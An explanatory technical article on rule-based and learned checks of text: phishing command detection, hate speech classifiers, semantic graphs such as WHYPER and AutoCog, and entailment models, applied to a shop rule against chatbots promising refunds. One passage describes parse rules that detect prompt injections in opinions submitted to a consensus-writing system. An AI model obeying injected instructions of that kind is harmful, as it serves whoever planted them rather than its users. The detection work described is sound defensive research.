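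Their program restores missing full stops, splits the text into sentences and parses them. It then picks out questions and commands and ignores everything else. It recognises four kinds of command:

- a sentence that starts with a verb, such as "Open the door"
- "please" followed by a verb
- "you" followed by a word such as "should" or "could"
- a verb of desire with "you" as its object, as in "I urge you to come in"

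The program extracts the verb and its object from each command and checks whether the pair is on a list. "Please reset the router" becomes (reset, router). The listed pairs that Kim and colleagues showed in their conference slides include (give, password) and (send, money).

They could have written the list by hand, as they suggest a bank might. Instead they derived it from 100,000 phishing emails and 100,000 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron, using a statistic called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It multiplies how common a term is in one collection by how rare it is elsewhere. In a common form, adapted to this task, the score of a pair $p$ is

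$$\text{TF-IDF}(p) = \text{tf}(p) \times \ln\frac{N}{n(p)}$$

where $\text{tf}(p)$ is the pair's frequency in the phishing emails, $N$ is the number of ordinary emails, and $n(p)$ is the number of ordinary emails that contain the pair. Kim and colleagues kept every pair that scored above 0.45, which gave them 508. Adding synonyms and reducing words to their base forms expanded the list to 1,709 pairs.

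TF-IDF has a weakness when used for this purpose, because a very common pair can score well even if it is equally common in harmless text. The following numbers are invented, and the last column uses the odds-based score with which Fei and colleagues ranked keywords for their educational chatbots:

| Pair | Phishing emails containing it, out of 100,000 | Ordinary emails containing it, out of 100,000 | TF-IDF | Odds-based score |
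|---|---|---|---|---|
| (call, me) | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.32 | 1 |
| (give, password) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 92 |

In this example, (call, me) does not help distinguish phishing from ordinary email, yet TF-IDF ranks it well above (give, password). The odds-based score ranks (give, password) higher.

Kim and colleagues tested the program on the remaining 87,048 phishing emails and an equal number from Enron:

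| | Phishing | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56,616 | 14,168 |
| Not flagged | 30,432 | 72,880 |
| Total | 87,048 | 87,048 |

The error rates follow directly:

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{30{,}432}{87{,}048} = 35.0\%$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{14{,}168}{87{,}048} = 16.3\%$$

Precision was 80.0% (56,616 of 70,784), but half the emails in the test were phishing, and precision would fall sharply in an inbox where few are. The rates also describe the whole program, including a separate part that looked for private questions. That part turned each question into several possible database queries and treated the question as private if any query found an answer in a database of private facts.

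Kim and colleagues read 100 of the false alarms and found that 97% came from innocent uses of listed commands, such as "call me" or "pay" followed by a number. The private questions therefore probably caused very few of the false alarms. The researchers considered raising the TF-IDF threshold but expected this might cause more misses. They also suggested that a verb and its direct object may be too little to summarise a command, and proposed adding more of the sentence, such as the indirect object. That would distinguish "send me the money" from "send your landlord the money" but would not help with "call me".

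They also read 100 of the misses. Of these, 79 were only opening messages, meant to win the victim's trust before any explicit demand. One came from a supposed marketing manager for a gold mining company in Ghana, who described the gold and invited the reader to call or reply. If the sample is typical, about 24,000 of the 30,432 misses were opening messages. Leaving them out would reduce the false-negative rate to roughly 10%, although the program may also have caught some opening messages by accident.

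Kim and colleagues argue that missing an opening message matters less than it seems, since the demand has to come eventually and the program can catch it then. This is reasonable for phishing but does not apply to the refund rule, because B already leads the customer to expect the money and the assistant may never write anything more explicit.

### Why some pairs work better than others

An earlier study helps to explain the false alarms. In *Using Syntactic Features for Phishing Detection*, Park and Taylor (2015) compared the subjects and objects of eight common phishing-email verbs in phishing and ordinary email. After removing duplicates, they had 2,856 phishing emails from a 2005 collection, 25,706 reported in 2014, and 3,828 ordinary emails.

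For each verb they counted how often each object occurred and compared the counts using cosine similarity. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the counts for object $i$ in the two collections, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the verb takes the same objects in the same proportions in both collections, and 0 when it has no objects in common. Three of the verbs show how widely the results varied:

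| Verb | Commonest object in phishing (2005; 2014) | Commonest object in ordinary email | Similarity to ordinary email (2005; 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm | identity; information | meeting | 0.02; 0.05 |
| update | records; information | profile | 0.23; 0.42 |
| click | link; link | link | 0.91; 0.90 |

Park and Taylor concluded that how useful an object is depends on the verb. A list containing (confirm, identity) should therefore work fairly well, but one containing (click, link) will flag many newsletters.

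Subjects differed less, and "you" was the most common subject for most of the verbs in both kinds of email. Its true share was probably higher, because the parser could not supply the unstated "you" in commands such as "click here". The actor in a phishing command is nearly always the reader, so identifying the actor adds little. It matters more for the refund rule, because whether a promised refund breaks the shop's rule depends largely on who promises it.

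Parsing rules of this kind are still in use. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used seven to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a language model misbehave. The rules checked inputs, namely opinions submitted to a system that writes a consensus statement for a group. They match a root verb without a subject, verbs joined to it, "let's", "please", "do not", a subject without a modal verb as in "You stop that", and certain verb forms. A text with more than one command counts as an injection.

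Gudiño-Rosero built the method as a simple benchmark for two guard models. In its examples, "Leave the UK" is a command but also an ordinary political opinion. "Stop illegal immigration and start protecting citizens" contains two commands, so the rule could label it an attack. One guard model's written policy avoids this problem by explicitly allowing imperative language unless the writer asks the system to change the consensus. The parse identifies commands, but in these examples it does not distinguish those addressed to the government from those addressed to the language model.

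### Giving the links to a classifier

Developers can give the dependency links to a classifier, which learns which combinations matter, instead of writing a list of forbidden pairs. *'The Enemy Among Us'* (Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to hate speech that contains no openly hateful word, with "send them home" as its main example. The paper focuses on "othering", language that divides people into "us" and "them".

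They began with hateful tweets that contained at least two pronouns. In their test data, 17.6% of hateful tweets and 0.9% of harmless ones met this condition. Their parser could return 51 kinds of link, and they kept six, including subjects, objects and adverbs. For "send them all home we don't want them in our country", the links they kept include `dobj(send, them)`, `nsubj(want, we)` and `nmod:poss(country, our)`. They added the tweet's pronouns, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to these links. They then used Paragraph2Vec to turn the result into a list of 600 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and trained a small neural network to separate hateful from harmless texts.

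The first tests used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, and the best classifiers had F1 scores of 0.99 or more. But in one version of the training data, the researchers represented hateful tweets by the othering features and harmless tweets by ordinary dependency parses, so a classifier could have learned to tell the two formats apart without learning much about hate.

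The test on four separate sets of tweets is more informative. These are the results for a network trained on both the original tweets and the othering features:

| Target of the hate | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2 of 222 (1%) | 187 of 1,679 (11%) | 0.69 |
| Disability | 23 of 51 (45%) | 0 of 1,863 (0%) | 0.71 |
| Race | 3 of 73 (4%) | 13 of 1,803 (0.7%) | 0.89 |
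| Sexual orientation | 24 of 183 (13%) | 99 of 1,620 (6%) | 0.72 |

The published results table appears to swap the headings for misses and false alarms, since in places it lists more missed tweets than there were hateful ones. The figures above follow the paper's text, which says this classifier cleared every harmless tweet in the disability set and missed about half of the hateful ones. Alorainy and colleagues suggest that hate speech about disability may seldom use the language of "us" and "them".

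Their headline F1 scores are 0.81, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.72. The 0.81 for religion comes from another classifier, which also used sequences of words and other linguistic features. That classifier scored only 0.43 on race and 0.47 on sexual orientation, so neither classifier was best on all four kinds of hate. The preprint, *'The Enemy Among Us'* (Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues, 2018), had reported 0.93, 0.86, 0.97 and 0.98 for the same four kinds, using cross-validation. The later scores are a better guide to how such a classifier would perform on new text.

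The later test cannot show how much the dependency links contributed, because all its classifiers used the othering features. Earlier work by Pete Burnap and Matthew Williams, two of the same researchers, provides better evidence. According to Alorainy and colleagues, using dependency links alongside individual words and known hateful terms reduced false negatives by 7%, a modest gain.

A classifier of this kind might catch B if its training data contained enough similar promises. It could learn that an amount of money as the subject, together with "back" and "card", usually indicates a refund. The developers wouldn't have to write the pattern by hand, but the classifier would probably still misclassify the pending charge, since the links are the same in both cases.

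### Semantic roles and meaning graphs

Dependency labels describe grammar, which does not always match who does what. The refund is the object in "The shop doubled the refund" and the subject in "The refund doubled", though the same thing happens to it in both. Semantic role labelling instead marks the part each phrase plays in the action. In "We collect email address", an example from *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), "we" is the agent, "collect" is the action, and "email address" is what the agent acts on.

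The labels are usually numbered, and each number's exact meaning depends on the verb. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025), which uses language models for the task, gives the example of "abolish", where A0 is whoever gets rid of something and A1 is the thing abolished. A verb with several senses can have several sets of roles, which could help resolve some of the ambiguity in verb-object pairs. "Call me tomorrow" and "Call me Sam" both contain (call, me), but a role labeller should assign them different senses of "call".

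Privacy researchers use these roles to analyse written policies. One tool, Purpliance, turns each sentence into a record of who handles the data, what they do with it, which data they handle and why. Similar records might help check a chatbot's output, since the refund rule also depends on an actor, an action and an object. But Purpliance was designed to analyse companies' published privacy policies, not chatbot answers.

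Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, goes further and turns a whole sentence into a graph of concepts and the relations between them. It often gives nouns and verbs the same treatment. "You have my promise of a refund" would defeat the verb-object check, because its pair is (have, promise). An AMR graph should contain a promising event with the assistant as the promiser and the refund as the thing promised, much like the graph for A. In simplified form, the graphs for A and C look like this:

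```
A:  promise
        promiser: I
        recipient: you
        thing promised: refund
            amount: $40

C:  possible (negated)
        what is possible: promise
            promiser: I
            recipient: you
            thing promised: refund
```

In C, "cannot" negates the possibility of promising. The graph for B would contain the $40, the card and Friday, but no refund, because AMR represents what a sentence states and omits implicatures. Standard AMR also drops tense, so "The $40 will be back on your card" and "The $40 was back on your card" have the same graph. This makes AMR less suitable for the refund rule than the dependency parse, which keeps the word "will".

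Few published output checks from 2025 and 2026 use semantic roles or AMR, and tests of either against a list of prohibited actions are hard to find. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) cites earlier systems that used AMR to detect toxic content and fake news. A more recent example is the program in *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (Landes, Herur and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether a source document supports a model's answer.

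The program converts the source and the answer into AMR graphs and links parts of the two graphs that have similar meanings. Each link has a capacity, which is higher when the two parts and their surroundings are more alike. A maximum-flow algorithm, which calculates how much can pass through a network given the capacity of its links, then finds how strongly each part of the answer connects to the source. A graph neural network uses the result to classify the answer. Parts of the answer that the model made up should have few or weak connections to the source.

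Landes and colleagues report that their method did better than every automatic method they compared it with, including GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on four sets of questions and answers. Two of the sets had only 104 and 124 examples, and only 15% of each was used for testing, so each trained classifier was tested on about 16 or 19 examples. The researchers averaged five runs, but that cannot fully make up for so few examples.

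*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such methods become unreliable when the parser misreads ambiguous or complex language. It adds that a small difference between two graphs may not reflect an important difference in meaning.

This kind of check might catch B if the source were the customer's order record and it showed that staff had not approved a refund. But it would be testing a different rule. If staff had approved the refund, the record would support "I promise you a refund of $40", and the check would probably pass that sentence even though the policy forbids the assistant to make the promise.

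## Adding knowledge of what one action implies about another

To catch B, "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday", a check needs both a correct parse and a record that money returning to a customer's card is normally a refund.

General reference works are little help. Infoplease's *Synonyms of refund* reproduces the entry from WordNet, a database of English words that many programs use as a thesaurus. The entry lists the verbs "return", "repay", "give back" and "pay", none of which occurs in B. WordNet's definition of the noun, "money returned to a payer", is closer to B, but a program that only looks up synonyms ignores definitions. ConceptNet's *en refund (n)*, a page in a public graph of everyday knowledge, classes a refund as a type of payment and a rebate as a type of refund. The page has no link to cards or to money coming back.

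Developers can instead build a single-purpose semantic graph, a stored map of resources, their parts and the actions that people or programs can perform on them.

### How WHYPER finds an implied permission

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) applied semantic graphs to phone apps. An Android app needs the user's permission to read contacts or record sound, but its description often doesn't explain why. The researchers wanted a program to find sentences that imply a use for the permission, so that users could be warier of apps whose descriptions have none. A description seldom states that the app reads contacts, just as B doesn't state that the shop is giving a refund.

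The program works in five steps:

1. It splits the description into sentences and treats names such as "Google Maps" as single units.
2. It parses each sentence into dependency links.
3. It converts the links into a logic tree. The leaves are people and things, and the nodes above them are actions and relations.
4. It looks among the leaves for a resource in the permission's semantic graph.
5. From that leaf it climbs towards the top of the tree, comparing the actions it meets with those the graph lists for the resource.

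The graphs come from Android's programming documentation, which describes the software components that apps use. For contacts, the component's name supplies the resource, its variables supply the parts, and its functions supply the actions. Part of the graph looks like this:

```
contacts
    actions: insert, update, delete
    parts: number, email, location, birthday, anniversary

email
    actions: send, ...
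```

Pandita and colleagues illustrate the search with "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". The sentence implies that the app reads contacts, because it needs the friends' addresses. In simplified form, its logic tree is:

```
share
    who: you
    what: yoga exercise
    to: friends
    via
        email
        SMS
```

The program first looks for a leaf that means "contacts" and finds none. It then tries the parts of contacts and finds "email". From there it climbs through "via" to "share". The graph doesn't list "share" as an action for email, but it lists "send", and WordNet rates the two verbs as similar enough to match. The program therefore marks the sentence as implying access to contacts. It tries only the immediate parts of a resource because searching parts of parts would produce more false alarms.

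The graph lists email as a part of contacts, which is enough to get this sentence right even though the graph doesn't include the fact that emailing a friend requires the friend's address. The same steps would apparently also match "Send us an email if you find a bug", where the address belongs to the developer.

### WHYPER against a keyword search

The test used 581 app descriptions from Google Play, with roughly 200 for each of three permissions. At least two of the researchers read each of the 9,953 sentences, and they found 763 that described a need for the permission in question. They compared WHYPER with a keyword search. For the contacts permission, the keywords were "contact", "data", "number", "name" and "email".

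| Permission | WHYPER's hits | WHYPER's misses | WHYPER's false alarms | Keyword false alarms | WHYPER's recall minus keyword recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read contacts | 186 | 49 | 18 | 265 | +1.3 points |
| Read calendar | 241 | 42 | 47 | about 300 | +1.5 points |
| Record audio | 195 | 50 | 64 | 338 | −6.6 points |
| Total | 622 | 141 | 129 | about 900 | −1.2 points |

The paper doesn't give every count for the keyword search, but the two approximate figures follow from the differences in precision and recall that it does give. WHYPER's own rates come straight from the totals:

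$$\text{precision} = \frac{622}{622+129} = 82.8\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{622}{622+141} = 81.5\%$$

The paper's summary has lower averages, 80.1% and 78.6%, which don't match its counts. The false-positive rate was 129 out of 9,190, or 1.4%, compared with nearly 10% for keywords.

Keyword search had a precision of about 41% and a recall of about 83%. WHYPER doubled the precision by removing about six in seven of the false alarms, but its recall was slightly lower.

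Much of the improvement came from distinguishing different uses of a word. In "contact me if there is a bad translation", "contact" is an action, so WHYPER doesn't treat it as a resource. If an app helps children with "learning numbers", WHYPER doesn't take "numbers" to mean phone numbers, because the graph doesn't list learning as an action for them.

Recall could not rise much, because the keyword list already included several parts of each resource. Even the yoga sentence contains "email", so the keyword search would have found it. Only about 132 of the 763 sentences contained no listed word, and these are the ones that resemble B. WHYPER may have found some of them, but it missed about nine more sentences that the keyword search had found than it added.

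### Missing knowledge and false synonyms

One of the sentences WHYPER missed was "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle". The program correctly identified "mic" as the microphone and blowing into it as the action. But Android's documentation has no reason to mention blowing, so the graph did not record that an app must listen to the microphone to detect blowing.

"You can now turn recordings into ringtones" caused the opposite error. An app can do this with existing recordings, so it doesn't need permission to make new ones. WHYPER flagged the sentence because it contains "recordings" and the WordNet-based measure rated "turn" 93.3% similar to "start", one of the graph's actions for that resource. Pandita and colleagues traced most of the false alarms to bad matches between actions, and suggested using synonym lists made for the subject. WordNet would cause similar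 trouble for the shop because it lists "pay" as a synonym of "refund". A check that accepted this synonym could mistake "We will pay the $9 postage" for a promised refund.

Parsing errors caused many of the other mistakes. Some descriptions ran on for dozens of phrases without a full stop, and the parser could not recover the links between them.

The missing knowledge was easier to supply. After looking at the missed audio sentences, the researchers added blowing into a microphone and recording a call to the graph. WHYPER's recall for audio went from 6.6 points below the keyword search to 0.6 points above it, a gain of about 18 sentences, with no loss of precision. They left this result out of their main comparison to stay true to their proposed method. The result suggests that a few entries can improve recall substantially once somebody knows which ones are missing.

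### Learning the links from data

*AutoCog* (Qu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) replaced the documentation with the descriptions of 37,845 apps and the permissions each app requested. If apps whose descriptions mention blowing into a mic nearly always request permission to record, a program can learn the connection without anyone writing it down.

AutoCog first looks for noun phrases that go with a permission. It measures how much more likely an app is to request the permission when its description contains the phrase:

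$$\text{increase} = \frac{P(\text{permission} \mid \text{phrase}) - P(\text{permission})}{P(\text{permission})}$$

In the collection, 13.7% of apps requested access to contacts. If the share were 41.1% among apps that mention an "address book" (an invented figure), the relative increase would be 2. AutoCog combines this increase with a similar measure that starts from the permission, and keeps the 500 highest-scoring phrases for each permission. It also groups phrases with similar meanings, such as "map" and "interactive map", by comparing how strongly each relates to different Wikipedia articles.

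It then pairs these phrases with related words in the sentence, such as a verb or a possessive. A pair stays in the model if it occurs in enough app descriptions and if a large enough share of those apps, usually at least 80%, request the permission. The learned pairs include (blow, mic) for recording, (find, branch atm) for location and (deposit, check) for the camera. The last pair reflects that banking apps photograph checks, which Android's documentation probably wouldn't mention.

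Qu and colleagues compared WHYPER and AutoCog on ten permissions, using 1,635 descriptions. People had judged that 735 of these implied the permission. WHYPER missed 246 of the 735 and raised 83 false alarms, while AutoCog missed 58 and raised 52. About 200 of WHYPER's misses came from the seven permissions that its own researchers had not tested. Qu and colleagues built the graphs for those seven themselves, following WHYPER's method. WHYPER's recall was only 19% for writing to storage and 36% for the camera, because the relevant documentation covered few of the ways apps use them.

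These figures are not comparable with WHYPER's original ones. Qu and colleagues scored whole descriptions, so a program could get credit even if it had picked the wrong sentence. They also dropped three permissions that descriptions seldom explain, and chose AutoCog's matching thresholds by searching for the best-performing values. But both programs were tested on the same descriptions, and the difference in misses is too large for these choices to explain fully.

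AutoCog still made mistakes in linking phrases to permissions. It wrongly flagged "Set recordings as ringtone", which resembles the sentence that had misled WHYPER, because apps that mention recordings and ringtones often request permission to record. Qu and colleagues warn that the word "antivirus" could become linked to a permission merely because many antivirus apps request it. WHYPER caught "Ability to navigate to a Contact if that Contact has address", but AutoCog missed it because too few training examples paired "navigate" with "contact".

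A shop could train a similar model on its old customer service messages, using payment records to see which ones preceded a refund. The model would probably learn that "back on your card" implies a refund. If the shop often refunds late orders, the model might also learn that "sorry for the delay" implies a refund and flag apologies.

### A three-entry graph for refunds

Three entries are enough to catch B:

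| Entry | What the graph records | What matches in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refund has a part, a sum of money | "$40" |
| 2 | If that sum is back on the customer's card, the shop has refunded it | "be back on your card" |
| 3 | If the assistant says that a refund will happen, it is promising one | "will" |

The search runs much as it does in WHYPER. The check first looks for "refund" or a synonym and finds neither. It then looks for the part listed in entry 1, finds "$40", moves up the parse to the verb, and matches "be back on your card" with entry 2. Entry 3 links that result to a promise, so the check flags B. The parse rules for negation and reported speech still apply, so C and D pass.

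Suppose a customer asks about an order the shop cancelled, and the assistant replies, "We never took the payment, so the $40 will be back on your card by Friday". The graph flags this reply for the same reasons as B, although the shop has nothing to refund. The negation rule does not remove the flag, because "never" modifies "took".

The answer is accurate, because the $40 was only on hold and becomes available again if the shop never collects it. Holds on debit cards usually last one to seven days, according to the Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance.

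The developers could add a fourth entry that clears any sentence mentioning a hold or an uncollected payment. That would fix this error but wrongly clear "We had put refunds on hold, but the $40 will be back on your card by Friday". They could require the hold to apply to the $40 itself, but would then need to list the ways a sentence can say that.

Some refunds don't appear on a bank statement as money coming back. The payment company Stripe's help page *Where is my customer's refund?* explains that a refund issued soon after the charge can be processed as a reversal, which removes the charge from the statement and shows no separate refund. An assistant could therefore promise a refund without mentioning an amount or a card, by writing "The charge will drop off your statement by Friday". A new entry would catch that sentence, but customers could receive the same words about a hold that is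 about to expire.

General knowledge about payments cannot separate those two cases. The check needs the order record, which shows whether the shop collected this customer's money. Research on phone permissions has also moved beyond relying on the app's description alone. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) notes that methods such as WHYPER are limited when descriptions are vague, incomplete or misleading. *SCOPE* (2026) has a language model agent read the description and the privacy policy, and combines them with a record of the sensitive functions the app calls.

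### Actions that nobody listed

Somebody has to keep the graph current. At a shop, the payments team would know when a new kind of refund became possible, and customer service staff would notice new ways of describing it. The first version need not take long. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, estimates one to three days of research and four to eight hours of writing for each subject area, based on six configurations of one platform. It acknowledges that maintenance is expensive but argues that neglect costs more, because nobody notices the gaps until something goes wrong.

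Official documentation does not supply all of this knowledge. *Bamboo* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to search Android's code for functions that need a permission. In Android 15, it found 3,100 such functions whose permissions were not declared in the standard way in the online documentation. A graph built from the documentation, as WHYPER's was, would have the same gaps. *Bamboo* also found that older maps from functions to permissions go out of date as Android changes.

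Much larger graphs exist, but they tend to be less accurate. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) assembled 1.33 million pieces of everyday knowledge, largely from paid contributors, and asked other people to judge a sample. The judges accepted 91.3% as true or likely, compared with 41.7% for TransOMCS, a graph of 18.48 million entries that a program had extracted from web text. Hwang and colleagues argue that people will never build a graph by hand that covers every situation. *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022) makes the same point about automatically built graphs. Each would need entries for getting pneumonia, getting chickenpox, getting a bad flu and so on endlessly, and adding more is an inefficient way to close the gap.

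A refund check covers a much narrower subject, so a graph of modest size might handle most of what an assistant writes. The remaining wordings are harder to cover because people use a few expressions constantly and many others rarely, and collecting more text always turns up new ones. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in graphs that link verbs by entailment, such as "defeat" to "play" for sports teams. If a verb is missing from the graph, the graph has no entailments for it. Many published graphs of this kind reach only about 50% recall.

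When a verb is missing from the graph, one remedy is to replace it with the verbs whose numerical representations in a language model are closest to its own. For example, "obliterate" may be missing but close to "beat", and a team that beat another must have played it. On a set of 2,930 questions, this raised the highest recall the graph could reach by 25.1 points, to 74.3%, and slightly improved average precision, from 65.7% to 67.5%.

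The method works only on the starting statement. When McKenna and colleagues replaced missing verbs in the conclusion, average precision fell to 58.5%. The neighbours tend to be more common words with broader meanings. Broadening the starting statement is usually safe, because whatever follows from "beat" also follows from "obliterate". But broadening the conclusion can cause false positives. For example, a refund check that replaced "refund" with "payment" would flag "Your payment will go through by Friday".

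The developers also have to decide what the check does when an output matches nothing in the graph. If it passes the output by default, any gap in the graph could lead to a missed violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) considers AI agents whose instructions leave out the facts needed to tell whether an action is allowed. It argues that the graph's coverage determines which violations a check could detect even in principle, and suggests that the system ask for clarification when a relevant entry is missing. The refund check could similarly send any sentence that mentions money but matches no entry to a member of staff. In a shop, however, staff would then have to review a large share of the answers, most of them about prices.

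A graph can also store questions for a language model to answer, so that nobody has to list every wording. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses a policy as a set of facts, such as whether a request is harmful, and rules for combining them. A language model estimates the probability that each fact is true, and a logic program applies the rules. For the shop, one fact could be "the answer tells the customer that money is coming back".

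The researchers wrote four versions of their policy with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand. Increasing the number of facts from 4 to 16 reduced harmful answers from 4 to 1 on 200 unsafe prompts, and unnecessary refusals from 41 to 36 on 250 safe ones. Increasing it to 24 changed neither number. These differences are small, and they are based on answers that a model regenerated with the check's guidance, so they don't measure the check's own error rates. Still, a list of 16 facts is much shorter than any list of phrases would be, because the language model can match different wordings to each fact.

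## Testing whether an output entails a violation

A semantic graph can match only the actions that somebody has entered or a program has learned. An entailment model compares two whole texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It is trained on many labelled pairs, so it can often recognise that "I guarantee you'll get your money back" promises a refund, even if nobody listed that paraphrase. To check an output with this model, a shop supplies the assistant's answer as the premise and rewrites its rule as a hypothesis.

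### From a rule to a score

For the refund rule, the hypothesis is "The assistant promises the customer a refund". It describes the violation, so an entailment label means the output breaks the rule. Leaving out the rule's "not" is sensible because negation can mislead language models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

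The premise also needs to identify the speaker, which "I promise you a refund of $40" doesn't do. The check could instead give the model "The assistant told the customer, 'I promise you a refund of $40'". The premise should include the customer's question too, since what the assistant's reply implies depends on it.

For each pair, the model produces three numbers called logits, one per label. Call them $z_e$ for entailment, $z_n$ for neutral and $z_c$ for contradiction. Goldzycher and Schneider, whose hate speech check scored 79.4% on HateCheck, used BART-large, a language model that other researchers had trained on a large entailment dataset called MNLI. On the advice of the model's creators, they ignored the neutral logit and applied a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, to the other two:

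$$p = \frac{e^{z_e}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

They counted a text as hateful if $p$ was at least 0.5, which happens when $z_e$ is at least $z_c$. A three-way softmax would add $e^{z_n}$ to the denominator, so a high neutral logit would lower $p$. Without that term, the larger of two small logits determines the classification even when the text has almost nothing to do with the hypothesis.

Here is how the two versions might treat the refund outputs and a harmless message about a delivery (the logits are invented):

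| Output | $z_e$ | $z_n$ | $z_c$ | Three-way score | Two-way score | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I promise you a refund of $40" | 5.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Flag |
| B: "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday" | 0.3 | 4.0 | −0.7 | 0.02 | 0.73 | Flag |
| C: "I cannot promise you a refund" | −3.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Pass |
| D: "Your colleague wrote, 'We promise a refund'" | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.88 | Pass |
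| "Your $40 order will arrive by Friday" | −0.5 | 5.0 | −1.1 | 0.00 | 0.65 | Pass |

With a threshold of 0.5, the three-way test classifies everything correctly except B, which it labels neutral. The two-way test catches B but also flags D and the delivery message. Raising its threshold to 0.7 would stop it from flagging the delivery message, but at 0.8 it would miss B and still flag D.

Checks for made-up facts reverse the roles of the two texts. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version in which the evidence is the premise and each claim in the model's answer is a hypothesis. The answer's score is one minus the average probability of entailment. Averaging makes sense for measuring how much of an answer the evidence supports, but a single promise breaks the refund rule however many harmless sentences surround it. A refund check that scores sentences separately should therefore use the highest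 score. Long answers then cause more false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of harmless ten-sentence answers.

### Why B comes out neutral

Entailment datasets usually define a hypothesis as entailed if it is definitely correct given the premise, so a model that has learned this definition well should label B neutral.

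*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari et al., 2025) argues that entailment models should also accept what a text implies. It calls a hypothesis an implied entailment if the reader needs an extra step to reach it, such as applying world knowledge or an understanding of conversation. By this standard, B entails that a refund was promised when B is a reply to a request for money back.

To test existing models, they had Google's Gemini-Pro turn 10,000 examples of implied meaning from earlier datasets into premises. Each premise came with four hypotheses: one implied, one explicit, one neutral and one contradictory. People checked 200 of the resulting pairs, and a majority agreed with the dataset's label for 93.5% of them. Havaldar and colleagues then trained the same language model, T5-XXL, on each of four standard entailment datasets:

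| Training data | Estimated share of its entailments that are implied | Implied entailments recognised | Explicit entailments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 3.7% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 71.4% | 98.3% |

The model trained on ANLI recognised the most implied entailments. ANLI has the largest share of them, but it is also deliberately difficult, so the share may not be the only reason.

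Training on the new dataset raised T5-XXL's accuracy on implied entailments to 88.5%. Its accuracy on all hypotheses, including neutral and contradictory ones, was 92.4%, so the model had not simply started to label everything as entailment. Its accuracy on the older datasets hardly changed.

The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of text. A model trained on the conversations scored 69.5% on descriptions of social situations, and one trained on those descriptions scored 79.6% on the conversations. A shop would probably need to add its own examples of how people talk about refunds. These should include harmless uses of the same words, such as B in reply to a question about a pending charge.

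### Choosing a hypothesis

The wording of the hypothesis can matter as much as the choice of model. Goldzycher and Schneider tested several ways of claiming that a text is hateful, using the same model and the same HateCheck cases each time:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "That contains hate speech." | 79.4% |
| "This text is hateful." | 78.7% |
| "This is hateful." | 70.6% |
| "This text is hate speech." | 69.5% |
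| "That is hateful." | 66.6% |
| "That example is hate speech." | 66.6% |

The two worst wordings scored below the 68.8% that flagging every case would achieve. Hypotheses with "contains" averaged 78.2% and those with "is" averaged 73.9%, but a developer could hardly have predicted that "This text is hateful" would beat "That is hateful" by 12 points. The only reliable way to choose is to try several wordings on labelled examples, which should be separate from those used to report the final accuracy. Goldzycher and Schneider chose their best wording on HateCheck itself, so its score of 79.4% is probably slightly too high. On ETHOS, a set of 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit, the same hypothesis scored 69.6%.

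For the refund rule, the wording of the hypothesis also determines how much the model has to infer. B doesn't strictly entail "The assistant promises the customer a refund", but it does entail "The assistant tells the customer that $40 will be back on their card". A strict test with the second hypothesis should catch B. It would also wrongly flag the same sentence when the $40 was only a pending charge, and miss "The charge will drop off your statement by Friday". The second hypothesis is effectively an entry from the semantic graph, so it has the same gaps.

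### Adding supporting hypotheses

A single hypothesis gave Goldzycher and Schneider many false alarms. The model flagged abuse aimed at objects or at individuals, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech, and every reply that condemned somebody else's hate. They therefore added supporting hypotheses, each testing one more fact about the text, and wrote rules for combining the answers:

- **Target.** The model tests "This text is about women", "This text is about Muslims" and so on. If none of the protected groups appears, the check clears the text.
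- **Stance.** If the text contains a quotation, the check replaces it with X. It flags the text only if the quotation is hateful and the rest of the text entails "This text supports X".
- **Self-reference.** If the text entails "This text is about myself", the check treats any slur as reclaimed and clears the text.
- **Animal comparisons.** If the text mentions a protected group, has a negative sentiment and is about animals such as rats or insects, the check flags it.

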